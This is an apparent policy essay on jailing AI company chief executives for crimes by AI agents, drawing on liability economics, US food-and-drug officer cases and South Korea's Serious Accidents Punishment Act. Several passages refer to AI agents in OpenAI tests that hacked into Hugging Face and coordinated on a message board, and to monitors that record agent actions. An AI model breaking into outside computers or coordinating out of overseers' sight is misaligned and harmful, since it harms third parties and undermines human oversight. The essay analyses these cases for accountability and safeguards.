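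*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) found that a strict prison rule can fail to produce the best level of care because imprisonment is itself a loss to society. In its model, a worker chooses how careful to be, and any accident brings a prison term that grows with the damage. Society's loss from an accident is the damage, the expense of the prison and the prisoner's lost time, but the worker considers only his own time. A longer sentence makes him more careful, but it also increases society's loss from each accident, which raises the level of care that would be best for society. He always falls short of that level unless he also suffers a large loss of reputation that does not count as a loss to society. Similar results hold for executives, according to the paper.

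The result applies when people choose how much care to take on a sliding scale. In a yes-or-no choice, like the one over the invented safeguard, the threat of strict liability can be enough. The result also depends on counting the prisoner's suffering as a loss to society. Some people would refuse to count a burglar's suffering, but it is harder to justify excluding that of an executive who took every precaution.

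### If prison depended on negligence

A rule that jailed only negligent executives would avoid much of this difficulty and could also deter more strongly. Because a careful executive would face no penalty, fitting the safeguard would save her the whole expected penalty of 0.10 × q × $50 million, and she would choose it once q passed 20%.

| Chance of conviction after a crime (q) | Expected penalty without the safeguard | With it, under the chief-executive rule | With it, under a negligence rule | Choice under the chief-executive rule | Choice under a negligence rule |
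|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | $100,000 | None | Skip | Skip |
| 25% | $1.25 million | $500,000 | None | Skip | Fit |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $1 million | None | Fit | Fit |

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use this reasoning to argue that companies should be strictly liable for harm, so that prices reflect the accidents that happen despite due care, but that individuals should be fined or imprisoned only for negligence. The threat of prison could then make people careful without anyone going to prison, as long as courts made no mistakes.

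The table overstates how well the negligence rule deters because it uses the same q for both rules. A prosecutor who has to prove carelessness will lose some cases that she would win under strict liability. On the invented figures, negligence still deters more if fewer than 40% of the careless executives whom strict liability would convict would escape conviction under negligence, and less if more than 40% would. The failed prosecution of Ford over the Pinto suggests that carelessness can be hard to prove, although that charge required recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

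Courts also sometimes find defendants negligent by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear this may take too much care or avoid worthwhile activities. This is a weakness of the negligence rule, but it gives little reason to prefer the chief-executive rule, which would convict careful executives even when the court got every fact right.

### Why threaten a person as well as the company

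A company that expects to pay for all the harm already has a reason to buy the safeguard. Threatening its chief executive helps only where that reason fails, as when the company cannot pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) treats inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit as central to the choice between liability and safety regulation. Suppose the company behind the invented agent has only $20 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it 6% of $20 million, or $1.2 million. Since the safeguard costs $3 million, the owners would rather not buy it. A small firm running a downloaded model could easily be in this position.

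A rich company may also fail to act because its managers' interests differ from its shareholders'. Shareholders with $100 million at stake would gain $3 million a year from the safeguard, but the chief executive would lose $1 million by choosing it. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where managers' pay depends on short-run profits. They add that a manager may have retired or changed jobs by the time wrongdoing is discovered.

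Companies have limited means of correcting this themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which an accident would do $500,000 of damage. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he takes care. Taking care costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected damage, so it is worth doing. But the company can at most withhold his pay of about $32,000, and cutting the risk of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to him, so he stays careless. If the state can also fine him $100,000, taking care reduces his expected loss by about $4,000, so he does it.

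The threat of prison can deter people who could never pay for the harm they might do. Polinsky and Shavell thought that even top officers were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps in very large corporations. The people who run the leading AI companies today are generally much richer than that, so a fine could take a great deal from them if the law stopped their companies from paying it.

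The case for targeting chief executives rests on their power over employees. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, describes managers as prime targets for incentives for this reason, and thinks that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers' own behaviour. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for both individuals and companies. A legislature could accept both points and still punish only individuals who were at fault.

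*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a law review note, uses the California power company PG&E to argue against relying on fines. In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that regulators blamed on a poorly maintained power line. The criminal fine was $3.5 million, and the company also agreed to almost $2 billion in civil fines and about $13.5 billion in settlements covering several fires. Three months after the plea, its equipment started another fire, which killed four people. The note treats this as a failure of deterrence, though it is weak evidence because no company can repair years of neglect in three months. The note also counts dozens of fires since and argues that customers bear the cost.

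PG&E is an awkward example for the chief-executive rule. Bill Johnson, the chief executive who delivered the guilty plea, had no connection with the company when the fire happened. Geisha Williams, who ran it then, had presumably done nothing that California's manslaughter or arson laws would punish. Under the note's approach, one would therefore look for the people who chose to break the law. Under the chief-executive rule, a legislature would have to decide whether to punish the executive who released an AI system or the one in office when it committed a crime. Punishing the one in office would let an executive who planned to leave within months take the bonus and pass most of the risk to her successor. But an executive punished for releasing a system might go to prison over one that other people had since altered.

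### Pay that offsets the threat

Companies could respond by paying their chief executives more for bearing the risk. The employee in Polinsky and Shavell's example gets such a raise. His expected pay is $33,000, of which $30,000 is for the work, $2,000 is for taking care and $1,000 makes up for the risk of the fine. The raise does not cancel the deterrent, because he receives it as part of his ordinary wage and still pays the fine if an accident happens. Even with the raise, the company's expected costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

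At a q of 50%, the company that releases the invented agent would likewise have to pay a careful chief executive about $1 million a year extra, or more if she dreaded prison more than simply multiplying by the odds would suggest. Shareholders and customers would bear that cost. She would still fit the safeguard, because doing so would still save her $1.5 million.

Segerson and Tietenberg show that when pay can adjust freely, fining the company has the same effect as fining the worker. This holds only if the company can see how careful the worker is and both can afford the fine. Fining both for the full damage leads to excessive caution. For a similar reason, Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's damages by whatever the employee pays. If a chief-executive rule were added to full civil damages, the company would pay for the same harm twice, once in damages and again through its chief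 executive's salary.

A bonus for skipping the safeguard is more damaging than a general raise. The owners of the company with only $20 million save $3 million by skipping it and add $1.2 million to their expected damages, so they gain $1.8 million. They could give the chief executive $1.6 million of this, which is more than the $1.5 million the safeguard would save her, and both sides would profit. Shareholders who could lose the full $100 million would not offer this bonus, because they want the safeguard. A bonus can therefore most easily offset the threat of prison in companies that cannot pay for the harm, which are also the ones where the threat seemed most useful.

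Arlen and Kraakman note that companies have to pay employees for the risk of being held liable for accidents, but have no reason to pay them for the risk of liability for deliberate wrongs that the company does not want. An AI system's crime may look deliberate in the transcripts, but for a careful chief executive it is an accident, so she could demand a raise for that risk. Candidates who feared prison least would ask for the smallest raise, and the public might prefer to see other people in the job.

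### Looking for crimes and looking for risks

The approval requirement in the invented example makes a crime less likely without making it easier to detect. Many safeguards do both, and strict liability can discourage companies from adopting them. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a company that can choose whether to monitor its employees. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect one offence in two, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two crimes but adds half a fine to the company's expected bill, so a larger fine makes monitoring more expensive.

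The same could happen to a chief executive. Suppose that instead of the approval requirement, she can install a monitor that records everything the agent does. It cuts the chance of a serious crime from 10% to 4%, but the records raise her chance of conviction after a crime from 20% to 60%. Her expected penalty rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, so she would refuse the monitor even if it were free.

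How serious this is depends on whether the monitoring happens before or after an offence. A monitor that stops the agent before it reaches an outside computer prevents the harm and leaves a prosecutor little to charge, unless the law also punishes attempts. A search of old records, like the one Anthropic ran after the July incident, cannot prevent the offences it finds. If the rule covered tests, Anthropic's disclosure of what it found would have been evidence against its own chief executive. A company would protect its chief executive better by deleting its records or never looking at them.

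Monitors that only record may also prevent fewer crimes by AI agents than by people. In Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, employees behave better under monitoring because they fear punishment, and it is unclear how much AI agents respond to anything similar. If they respond less, the monitor benefits the executive less but still produces the same additional evidence against her. Hamdani and Klement make a related argument that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage its members from monitoring one another.

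The LessWrong commenter's objection to negligence rules, that they discourage companies from studying their models' dangers, supports strict liability. This and the opposing argument can both be right, because they concern information gathered at different times. A company studies a model's dangers before releasing it. Under strict liability, an alarming result cannot make the chief executive any guiltier, and it may help her avoid a crime. Once the system is in use, the company can look for crimes that have already happened, but strict liability gives it a reason not to.

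Each problem has a partial remedy. A court applying a negligence rule can treat the failure to test a dangerous model as negligent in itself. Under strict liability, the law can offer a lighter penalty to executives who report crimes. If q is 50%, an executive who keeps quiet about a known crime faces an expected penalty of $25 million, so she would report it if doing so guaranteed her a slightly smaller penalty. Her incentive to prevent the crime would hardly change, because she would still expect to pay about the same amount if it happened. If q is 5%, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is only $2.5 million, so the law would have to waive nearly all of the penalty to get her to report.

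Arlen and Kraakman favour heavy penalties for companies that fail to monitor, investigate and report, and a smaller payment from those that do all three. The smaller payment would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a company that caused $1 million of harm and had a one-in-two chance of detection would pay $2 million. Courts can calculate such a sum, but they would find it much harder to calculate the equivalent prison term for a careful executive.

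### When nobody knows a safeguard that works

Sometimes no available safeguard will reduce the risk. Suppose the agent, if released, has a 10% chance of committing a serious crime whatever precautions the chief executive takes. At a q of 50%, releasing it exposes her to an expected penalty of $2.5 million, which she can avoid only by keeping the agent off the market. Under a negligence rule, she would be liable only if a court found the release itself unreasonable. Shavell's argument about activity is most useful to supporters of strict liability in cases like this, where taking care does not help and somebody has to ask whether the product should exist.

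The chief executive may still decide wrongly, because she weighs her own gain against her own punishment. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If the agent is worth $40 million a year to customers and shareholders but only $2 million to her, she will refuse to release it even though she should. A founder whose shares would gain $4 million from an agent worth $5 million in total would release it, even though the expected harm exceeds its value. The board could correct the executive's mistake by paying her about $600,000 more to bear the risk, although the raise would look like evasion. To correct the founder's mistake, the law would need to impose a heavier penalty or make his company pay for the harm.

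The threat of prison can influence a chief executive only through what she believes about the risk, and nobody can give her reliable figures for a real AI system. If her engineers tell her that a safeguard will reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, it appears to save her only $250,000, and she will skip it even if it would actually reduce the risk to 4%. OpenAI measured how its ChatGPT settings affected hacking only after the attack. The threat of prison could have helped if it had led someone to run that experiment before July.

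Strict liability does give companies a reason to run such experiments. A company that must pay for every crime profits from any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, including one that no court would have thought to require. Under a negligence rule, it gains nothing by going beyond the accepted standard, and hardly any accepted standard exists for AI agents. Arlen and Kraakman prefer strict liability for preventive measures partly because it uses the company's own knowledge and judges don't have to decide which precautions were right. This is a strong argument for making AI companies pay for harm without proof of fault, but a weaker one for imprisoning a chief executive whose company did all the research it could, because damages already provide this incentive.

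The threat of prison also deters less as a system is deployed more widely. Suppose the company deploys the invented agent in 100 separate businesses, with the original 10% and 4% risks and a q of 50% in each. The chief executive's chance of at least one conviction during the year is about 99% without the safeguard and 87% with it. If her first conviction costs her the equivalent of $50 million and further ones add little, the safeguard is worth only about $6 million to her, although it prevents an average of six crimes a year. If her gain from skipping it grew in proportion to the number of businesses, it would reach $100 million. Consecutive sentences would add to the threat only until they exceeded her remaining lifetime, whereas damages can grow with every crime until the company runs out of money.

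## American food and drug executives convicted without knowing

Since the 1940s, American courts have upheld the convictions of food and drug executives who did not know that their companies were breaking the law. The courts rely on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which an officer can be guilty of certain public health offences that they had the power to prevent, even if they did not know about them. The doctrine is the closest existing US law to the chief-executive rule. Its leading cases concern a mail-order drug business, a supermarket chain and an egg farm.

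### Three convictions

Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a New York company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. According to *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co* (1942), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, the company filled two mail orders from doctors in other states. One bottle of pills contained strychnine, although the official formula named on the label had dropped that ingredient nine months earlier. The digitalis tablets in the other bottle had less than half their stated strength. Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment beyond his general instructions to staff to fill doctors' orders. A jury convicted him on three counts but could not agree about the company. The judge fined him $500 on each count, suspended payment of two of the fines and put him on probation for 60 days.

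The appeal judges threw out the conviction, reasoning that if the law covered Dotterweich, it would also cover the clerk who packed the bottle. The Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on a "wholly helpless" public. He held that everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment was guilty, but he refused to say which employees that meant and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, answered that guilt is personal and that Congress had dropped from the bill a clause punishing officers who authorised or ordered a violation.

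John Park was the president of Acme Markets, which had 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at a warehouse in Baltimore, where they found mouse droppings in the meat room and a hole gnawed in a bale of lime Jello. When they returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and that, after the FDA wrote to him about Baltimore, he could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. He conceded that his system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

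An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. Six Supreme Court justices restored the verdict in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that executives in Park's position must look for and correct violations and, above all, set up measures that "will insure that violations will not occur". The Philadelphia letter counted against Park because it had warned him that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

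The defendants in the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) went to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 onwards, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella more and more often. The company tested its eggs only once before a new federal rule took effect in July 2010, and that sample was clean. The DeCosters had rid their Maine farms of salmonella by following consultants' advice. They hired the same consultants for Iowa but did not carry out the measures effectively there. Officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters.

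The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector and to selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour of shipping adulterated eggs. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the DeCosters accepted that they had enough authority to stop the sales if they had known. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He found that they had ignored the test results and had known that their employees deceived and bribed inspectors. The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one.

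### How an AI company's chief executive would fare

The doctrine applies only to public-welfare offences, which require no guilty knowledge and protect people from dangers they cannot easily guard against themselves. The food and drug law, for example, forbids holding food for sale in a way that leaves it contaminated, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, counted only three federal schemes that used the doctrine, apart from antitrust law: the food and drug laws, the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. Hacking, fraud and murder are not public-welfare offences, so a prosecutor could not have used the doctrine against OpenAI's chief executive after the Hugging Face break-in.

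The food and drug law also covers medical devices, which can include software, so the head of a company selling a misbranded AI diagnostic tool could probably be held liable already. For most other AI systems, Congress would have to create an offence, such as operating an agent that enters an outsider's computer without permission. It could fairly call this a public-welfare offence, since Hugging Face was no better able to inspect OpenAI's test than a shopper is to inspect an egg for salmonella. A court would not have to decide what the agent had intended, but the executive would be guilty of the new offence, with its own penalty, rather than of hacking.

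The executive must also have had a "responsible relation" to the violation. The judge told Park's jury that it did not have to convict him just because he was president. Justice Potter Stewart said in dissent that the rest of the instruction was circular, because it amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they thought him responsible. The prosecution had read out a company by-law that gave the chief executive general supervision of the business, and similar evidence would probably be enough against the head of an AI company. Unlike the chief-executive rule, the doctrine also covers other officers with the power to act, such as whoever could have stopped OpenAI's tests from resuming after the July 4 outage.

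Next, the prosecutor must prove that the executive had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. Not knowing about the violation is no defense if she could have set up a system that would have prevented it. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, but they could have ordered staff to run the company's existing monitors on the tests. Prosecutors would also look for a warning like Park's Philadelphia letter. Every AI chief executive has had such a warning, in public, since July 2026, although it concerned another company's models and included no instructions from a regulator.

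An executive can still argue in her defence that she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. Burger wrote that the food and drug law "does not require that which is objectively impossible". She has to produce some evidence that she was powerless, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she was not.

Whether this defence protects an AI executive depends largely on what she says was impossible. It may be impossible for any company to build a model that would never hack anyone, but a company can cut a test off from the internet. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a footnote, writing that even if no company president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent basic sanitary violations in 16 warehouses. Under this reasoning, OpenAI would have trouble claiming impossibility, because it believes its current monitors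 would have raised the alarm in time.

An agent for office work is a harder case, because it has to be online to be useful. Suppose its maker tests it for months, installs every known safeguard and has people approve risky actions, but the agent still breaks into a supplier's server. The maker could have prevented this only by not selling the agent. If a court counts that as the power to prevent the violation, the defence of being powerless is nearly worthless, because a chief executive can almost always stop selling a product. If the court does not, an executive who takes every known precaution is safe from conviction.

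None of the three cases settles this. The DeCosters did not claim they had been powerless, and Park's lawyer never asked for a jury instruction on the point. Judge Arlen Beam, who dissented in the egg case, considered salmonella inherent to large egg farms, given what was then known about keeping them clean. AI developers could say much the same about misbehavior in their models. An egg producer can hold back a batch that might be contaminated, but a model that passes every test may still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test.

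Under the chief-executive rule, proof that prevention was impossible would not help the defendant at all.

The food and drug law also protects a seller who, in good faith, obtained a signed guaranty from an American supplier that the goods were not adulterated or misbranded. If an AI statute copied this provision, the furniture retailer could ask its AI supplier to guarantee that the chatbot would not deceive customers. The supplier could not honestly promise that, but it might guarantee that the model had passed specified tests. The guaranty would then protect the retailer's chief executive, and prosecutors would turn to the supplier, which knew most about the model.

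### Whether carelessness is required

It is unclear whether the doctrine imposes strict liability. Stewart thought the majority in Park had described negligence, and Judge Raymond Gruender agreed in the egg case. Both could point to Burger's statement that an executive can usually prevent a violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. Gruender added that without a negligence requirement, an officer who failed to prevent every possible violation would be a criminal.

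Buell rejects this reading. In his view, the court said plainly that the prosecution need not prove awareness of wrongdoing, and it never examined how large the risk was or what Park thought about it. The court also noted that in 1948 the Senate voted to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, and that Congress then dropped the amendment. That history shows only that Congress did not want to require gross negligence. The offence may still require ordinary carelessness.

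The evidence of carelessness was much stronger in the cases with heavier sentences. Nobody showed that Dotterweich had been careless, and he received a fine and probation. The DeCosters went to prison, but the trial judge found that they knew or should have known of the risks and the remedies. Both judges who upheld their sentences relied on that finding, so their case gives little support to a rule that would imprison a chief executive who had taken every reasonable precaution.

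### Limits on punishing without a guilty mind

The offence in all three cases was a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, though the law that applied to Park allowed up to three years for a second conviction, without proof of intent. Under the chief-executive rule, a chief executive could face the maximum sentence for the AI system's crime. That maximum is ordinarily 20 years for federal wire fraud, which covers deception by telephone or over the internet, and can be life for homicide.

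Buell traces the doctrine to older cases that resembled modern regulation more than criminal law. In 1831, for example, a New York court upheld a $200 fine on a director of a company that had failed to maintain its turnpike. He finds the doctrine objectionable but perhaps tolerable, because it is confined to misdemeanours and allows the impossibility defence. He thinks extending it to serious crimes that require intent would take a fundamental change in Anglo-American thinking about punishment. Nobody can commit fraud by accident, he argues, because it involves planning to deceive.

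When a criminal statute does not mention a state of mind, American courts usually presume that Congress meant to require one. In Morissette v. United States (1952), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken spent bomb casings from a military range, believing they were abandoned. The court accepted that minor regulatory offences need not require intent but refused to extend that exception to theft. In Staples v. United States (1994), the defendant had an unregistered rifle that had been altered to fire automatically. The court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew it could fire automatically, partly because the penalty was severe. Congress could overcome this presumption by stating clearly that the chief-executive rule does not require a guilty mind. The rule would still have to satisfy the constitutional guarantee that nobody loses their liberty without due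 process.

Business groups argued in the egg case that due process forbids prison for any strict-liability offence, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the litigation, *United States v. DeCoster*. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, holding that a public-welfare offence does not require a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation and Congress intended the result. It considered a maximum of one year in prison relatively small, and contrasted this with another court's ruling that two years for a felony was not. The chief-executive rule would fail the penalty and reputation conditions whenever the AI system's crime was a serious felony, but it might meet them for petty offences.

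These conditions may be less firm than they appear. Frankfurter pointed out in Dotterweich that the Supreme Court allowed a narcotics prosecution without proof of knowledge in 1922, although the offence carried up to five years in prison. Gruender noted that a person can go to prison under a strict-liability law for something he did himself.

The chief-executive rule is more vulnerable because it also imposes vicarious liability. A federal appeals court in 1999 and the highest courts of Georgia, Minnesota and Pennsylvania had ruled against imprisoning people for other people's offences without proof of personal blame. Gruender agreed that such imprisonment would raise serious due-process concerns. He and Judge Diana Murphy, who wrote the lead opinion, avoided the problem by finding that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak. The rule's drafters could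 try something similar by making it a crime to release an AI system that later does certain kinds of harm, so that the executive would be punished for her own decision. But this would be a different offence, and it would not apply to a successor who took office after the release.

Beam would have struck down the DeCosters' prison sentences. He wrote that no precedent allowed imprisonment without some measure of a guilty mind, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to jail. The government had conceded that nobody at Quality Egg knew the eggs were contaminated, and when the FDA alerted the company, it recalled hundreds of millions of eggs at great expense. This is a strong objection to jailing a careful executive, but it applies poorly to the DeCosters, who had years of positive tests from their barns and hens and had already seen in Maine which precautions worked.

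The DeCosters also argued that three months in prison was cruel and unusual punishment. The court compared the sentences with the harm and the DeCosters' part in it, and found that they were not grossly disproportionate, noting that one child had spent eight days in intensive care. If a chief executive were serving years for an AI system's homicide, the harm would be as serious, but she might have played no part in it beyond running the company. American courts rarely overturn prison sentences as cruel and unusual, so she would have a better chance with the due-process argument.

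### Sharing the blame for a company's crime

Justice Murphy objected partly to the stigma of a conviction, which he thought unjustified for a man who had neither taken part in the offence nor known of it. In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, the philosopher and lawyer Amy Sepinwall (2014) argues that executives can deserve punishment even in those circumstances, because their position makes them share the blame for the company's crime. She does not rely on deterrence, because she accepts that the state may not punish innocent people merely to frighten others. She also rejects treating the doctrine as a negligence rule, which she thinks would defeat its purpose.

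In *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law*, Sepinwall compares punishing executives with rewarding them for their company's success. Her example is Flamin' Hot Cheetos, a snack that a janitor supposedly invented. The company's president had little to do with it, yet people thought it right to praise him when it sold well. Chief executives also receive bonuses when their companies meet earnings targets, whether or not anyone can show that they made the difference. Sepinwall argues that if executives can share credit for something they did not do, they can also share blame. She traces this shared blame to the especially strong commitment that a company expects from its leaders.

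Leaders of AI companies receive credit for models that other people built. But an unearned bonus does an executive no harm, so a company needs much less reason to pay it than the state needs to imprison her. Comparing reward with punishment would more easily justify taking back the bonus than sending her to prison.

Even if Sepinwall is right, her argument does not support the chief-executive rule. She thinks an executive who took no part in a crime deserves a significantly milder response than the person who committed it, but the rule would give the executive the offender's penalty. In the 2014 article, she also requires a crime that properly belongs to the company. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been such a crime, because no employee seems to have had a guilty mind. A legislature would have to decide that an AI system's acts can make a company guilty of a crime before the chief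 executive could share that guilt.

Buell agrees that chief executives can bear serious moral responsibility for what happens in their companies, but he doubts that criminal law can turn this responsibility into criminal guilt, because a large firm works by dividing up tasks. The head of an oil company cannot inspect every well, so her duty is to delegate properly. If she does that and a rig still explodes, any punishment she receives is for someone else's mistake.

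Buell tests this view on an invented chief executive, Clara, who tells her engineers to build a car that costs no more than $15,000 and weighs no more than 1,500 pounds. She discourages bad news and never asks how they met the limits. They used a cheap fuel tank that explodes in rear collisions, and 500 people die. Buell finds even Clara hard to convict, because all cars carry some risk and it is difficult to say how cheap is too cheap. If her engineers had told her that the only tank that fitted might be unsafe and she had said to build the car anyway, she would probably be reckless. An AI chief executive who sets a launch date and shows no interest in how her staff will meet it is in much the same position. If they tell her that the safety tests are unfinished and she launches anyway, the case against her is far stronger, and a prosecutor would not need strict liability to make it.

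When an executive delegates work to an AI system instead of engineers, there may be no guilty subordinate to punish, which gives the public a stronger reason to hold the executive responsible. But she may have chosen the system as carefully as anyone could, and the absence of another defendant does not make her more blameworthy.

### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

There appears to be no reliable count of prosecutions under the doctrine. Sepinwall calls the doctrine the most common form of strict criminal liability, but prison terms seem to be rare. When the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences in 2016, it cited two earlier prison sentences under the same law. An appeals court upheld a three-month term in 1943 for a company president who had shipped adulterated eggs, and a court upheld nine months in 2011 for an executive named Higgins. Beam pointed out that Higgins had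 taken part in decisions to run unauthorised trials on patients, which makes his case a poor example of an executive convicted without knowing about the crime.

The FDA has sometimes threatened more prosecutions than followed. In March 2010, as drug recalls rose sharply, its commissioner told a senator that the agency intended to consider misdemeanour charges against responsible executives. Johnson & Johnson alone announced more than 50 recalls between the start of 2010 and spring 2011. According to Sepinwall, the authorities never charged any executives over the recalls.

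There also appears to be no study that isolates the doctrine's effect on safety. Such a study would be difficult because inspections, recalls, lawsuits and new regulations affect the same companies. The egg rule of July 2010, for instance, took effect in the middle of the salmonella outbreak. Executives had faced possible prison without proof of knowledge for 67 years when Quality Egg shipped its contaminated eggs, and the DeCosters still had not cleaned their barns. But any outbreaks that the threat of prison prevented would not appear in court records. A newspaper columnist whom Sepinwall quotes thought that prosecuting a BP executive after an earlier explosion in Texas would probably have averted the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but this is a guess. Deterrence also depends heavily on the chance of conviction, so a doctrine that prosecutors seldom use cannot show what regular enforcement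 would achieve.

Federal policy has recently moved against strict-liability offences. *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (Trump, 2025), an executive order of May 9, calls them "generally disfavored". It tells agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement first and to focus criminal cases on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. Any new regulation that creates a strict-liability crime must go through White House review. Trump issued a similar order in his first term, which the Biden administration revoked, according to Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds (2025) in *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*. Their law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), thought the new order's practical effects might be limited.

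The order would not prevent Congress or a state from enacting the chief-executive rule. It covers only federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, and it exempts laws and regulations on national security and defence. It also gives defendants no rights enforceable in court. But if Congress left a federal agency to write the AI offence as a regulation, and the national-security exemption did not apply, the agency would have to justify omitting the guilty-mind requirement to a White House that has called such crimes "absurd and unjust".

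## South Korea's law that can jail chief executives after a workplace death

South Korea has tried one part of the chief-executive rule, the personal threat of prison, on a large scale. Since January 2022, its Serious Accidents Punishment Act has let courts imprison the head of a company after a worker dies. American prosecutors seldom use the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but Korean authorities opened more than 1,200 cases under the Act in about three and a half years. The government also publishes counts of workplace deaths, one of which goes back decades. Because the Act punishes only executives who have neglected a duty, it can help show whether the threat of prison prevents harm, but not whether removing the need for fault would prevent more.

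### What the Act requires

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) requires the head of the business to set up and run a safety management system with enough staff and money, have a plan to stop accidents from recurring, obey official orders to correct problems, and take the managerial steps needed to comply with other safety laws. These duties extend to contractors' workers where the company actually controls the site. Before the Act, courts tended to punish plant managers while chief executives at head office neglected safety spending, according to a lawyer in The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*.

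If the head of the business neglects one of these duties and a worker dies as a result, the penalty is at least a year in prison, a fine of up to a billion won (about $750,000), or both. The company can also be fined up to five billion won, unless it took proper care. The older safety law already allowed up to seven years in prison for a death, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Head of the Group May Be Detained*. The Act added a minimum prison term for the head of the business.

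A prosecutor has to prove both the neglect and its connection with the death. An executive who has done everything the Act requires is not guilty even if a worker dies, so this is not strict liability. Under an AI law on the Korean pattern, the questions would include, for example, what OpenAI's chief executive had done to stop trouble from recurring after the July 4 outage, and whether the company's leaders would have learned about the agents' message board through a proper reporting system.

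The Act already covers some AI products. As well as workers' deaths, it applies to deaths among the public caused by defects in certain products, public facilities or public transport. It defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property. A delivery robot would seem to fit this definition, so its maker's chief executive might face prison if a pedestrian died from a design defect because the executive had neglected the Act's safety duties. A chatbot running on a server probably would not fit.

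At first the workplace rules covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least five billion won. In January 2024 they expanded to cover businesses with five to 49 employees, about 837,000 firms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). Businesses with fewer than five employees are still exempt.

### The Aricell fire

On June 24, 2024, lithium batteries exploded on the second floor of Aricell's factory in Hwaseong. The fire killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreigners. Choi Ki-chul (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Confirms Four Years for Aricell Chief* that prosecutors found earlier warnings. Batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022. Two days before the fire, another exploded, and the company moved others from the same production run into the workshop and stacked them there without testing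 them.

A trial court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son Park Joong-un, a senior manager, to 15 years in prison each. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the sentences to four years for the father and seven for the son, and the Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentences on October 20. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reports that the appeals court took account of settlements with the families and overturned some of the charges.

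One of those charges concerned emergency exits. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between the exit and the area where 21 of the victims died. But the appeals court read the safety regulations as requiring an emergency exit in each building, not on each floor, and the building had one on the first floor. The court also found no clear legal standard for emergency passageways. It accepted that the chief executive had set no criteria for judging how well his safety managers did their jobs, but was not convinced that this had led to the deaths.

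These rulings show a drawback of requiring a breach of duty, since a badly written regulation can defeat part of a strong case. The problem would be worse for AI, because few regulations specify how to seal off a test or when a person must approve an agent's action. Under the chief-executive rule, a prosecutor would not need to find a specific regulation the executive had broken. Despite the gaps in the safety regulations, the courts convicted Park because he had no procedure for finding hazards that suited a lithium battery factory, no proper accident-prevention budget and no manual for responding to a fire or explosion.

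Aricell had written rules and a plan for assessing risks. The Supreme Court held that these did not satisfy the Act because they ignored the particular dangers of lithium. The company had also carried out no assessment since 2023. An AI developer with a general safety policy could fail the same test if the policy did not cover agents that can find and exploit software flaws.

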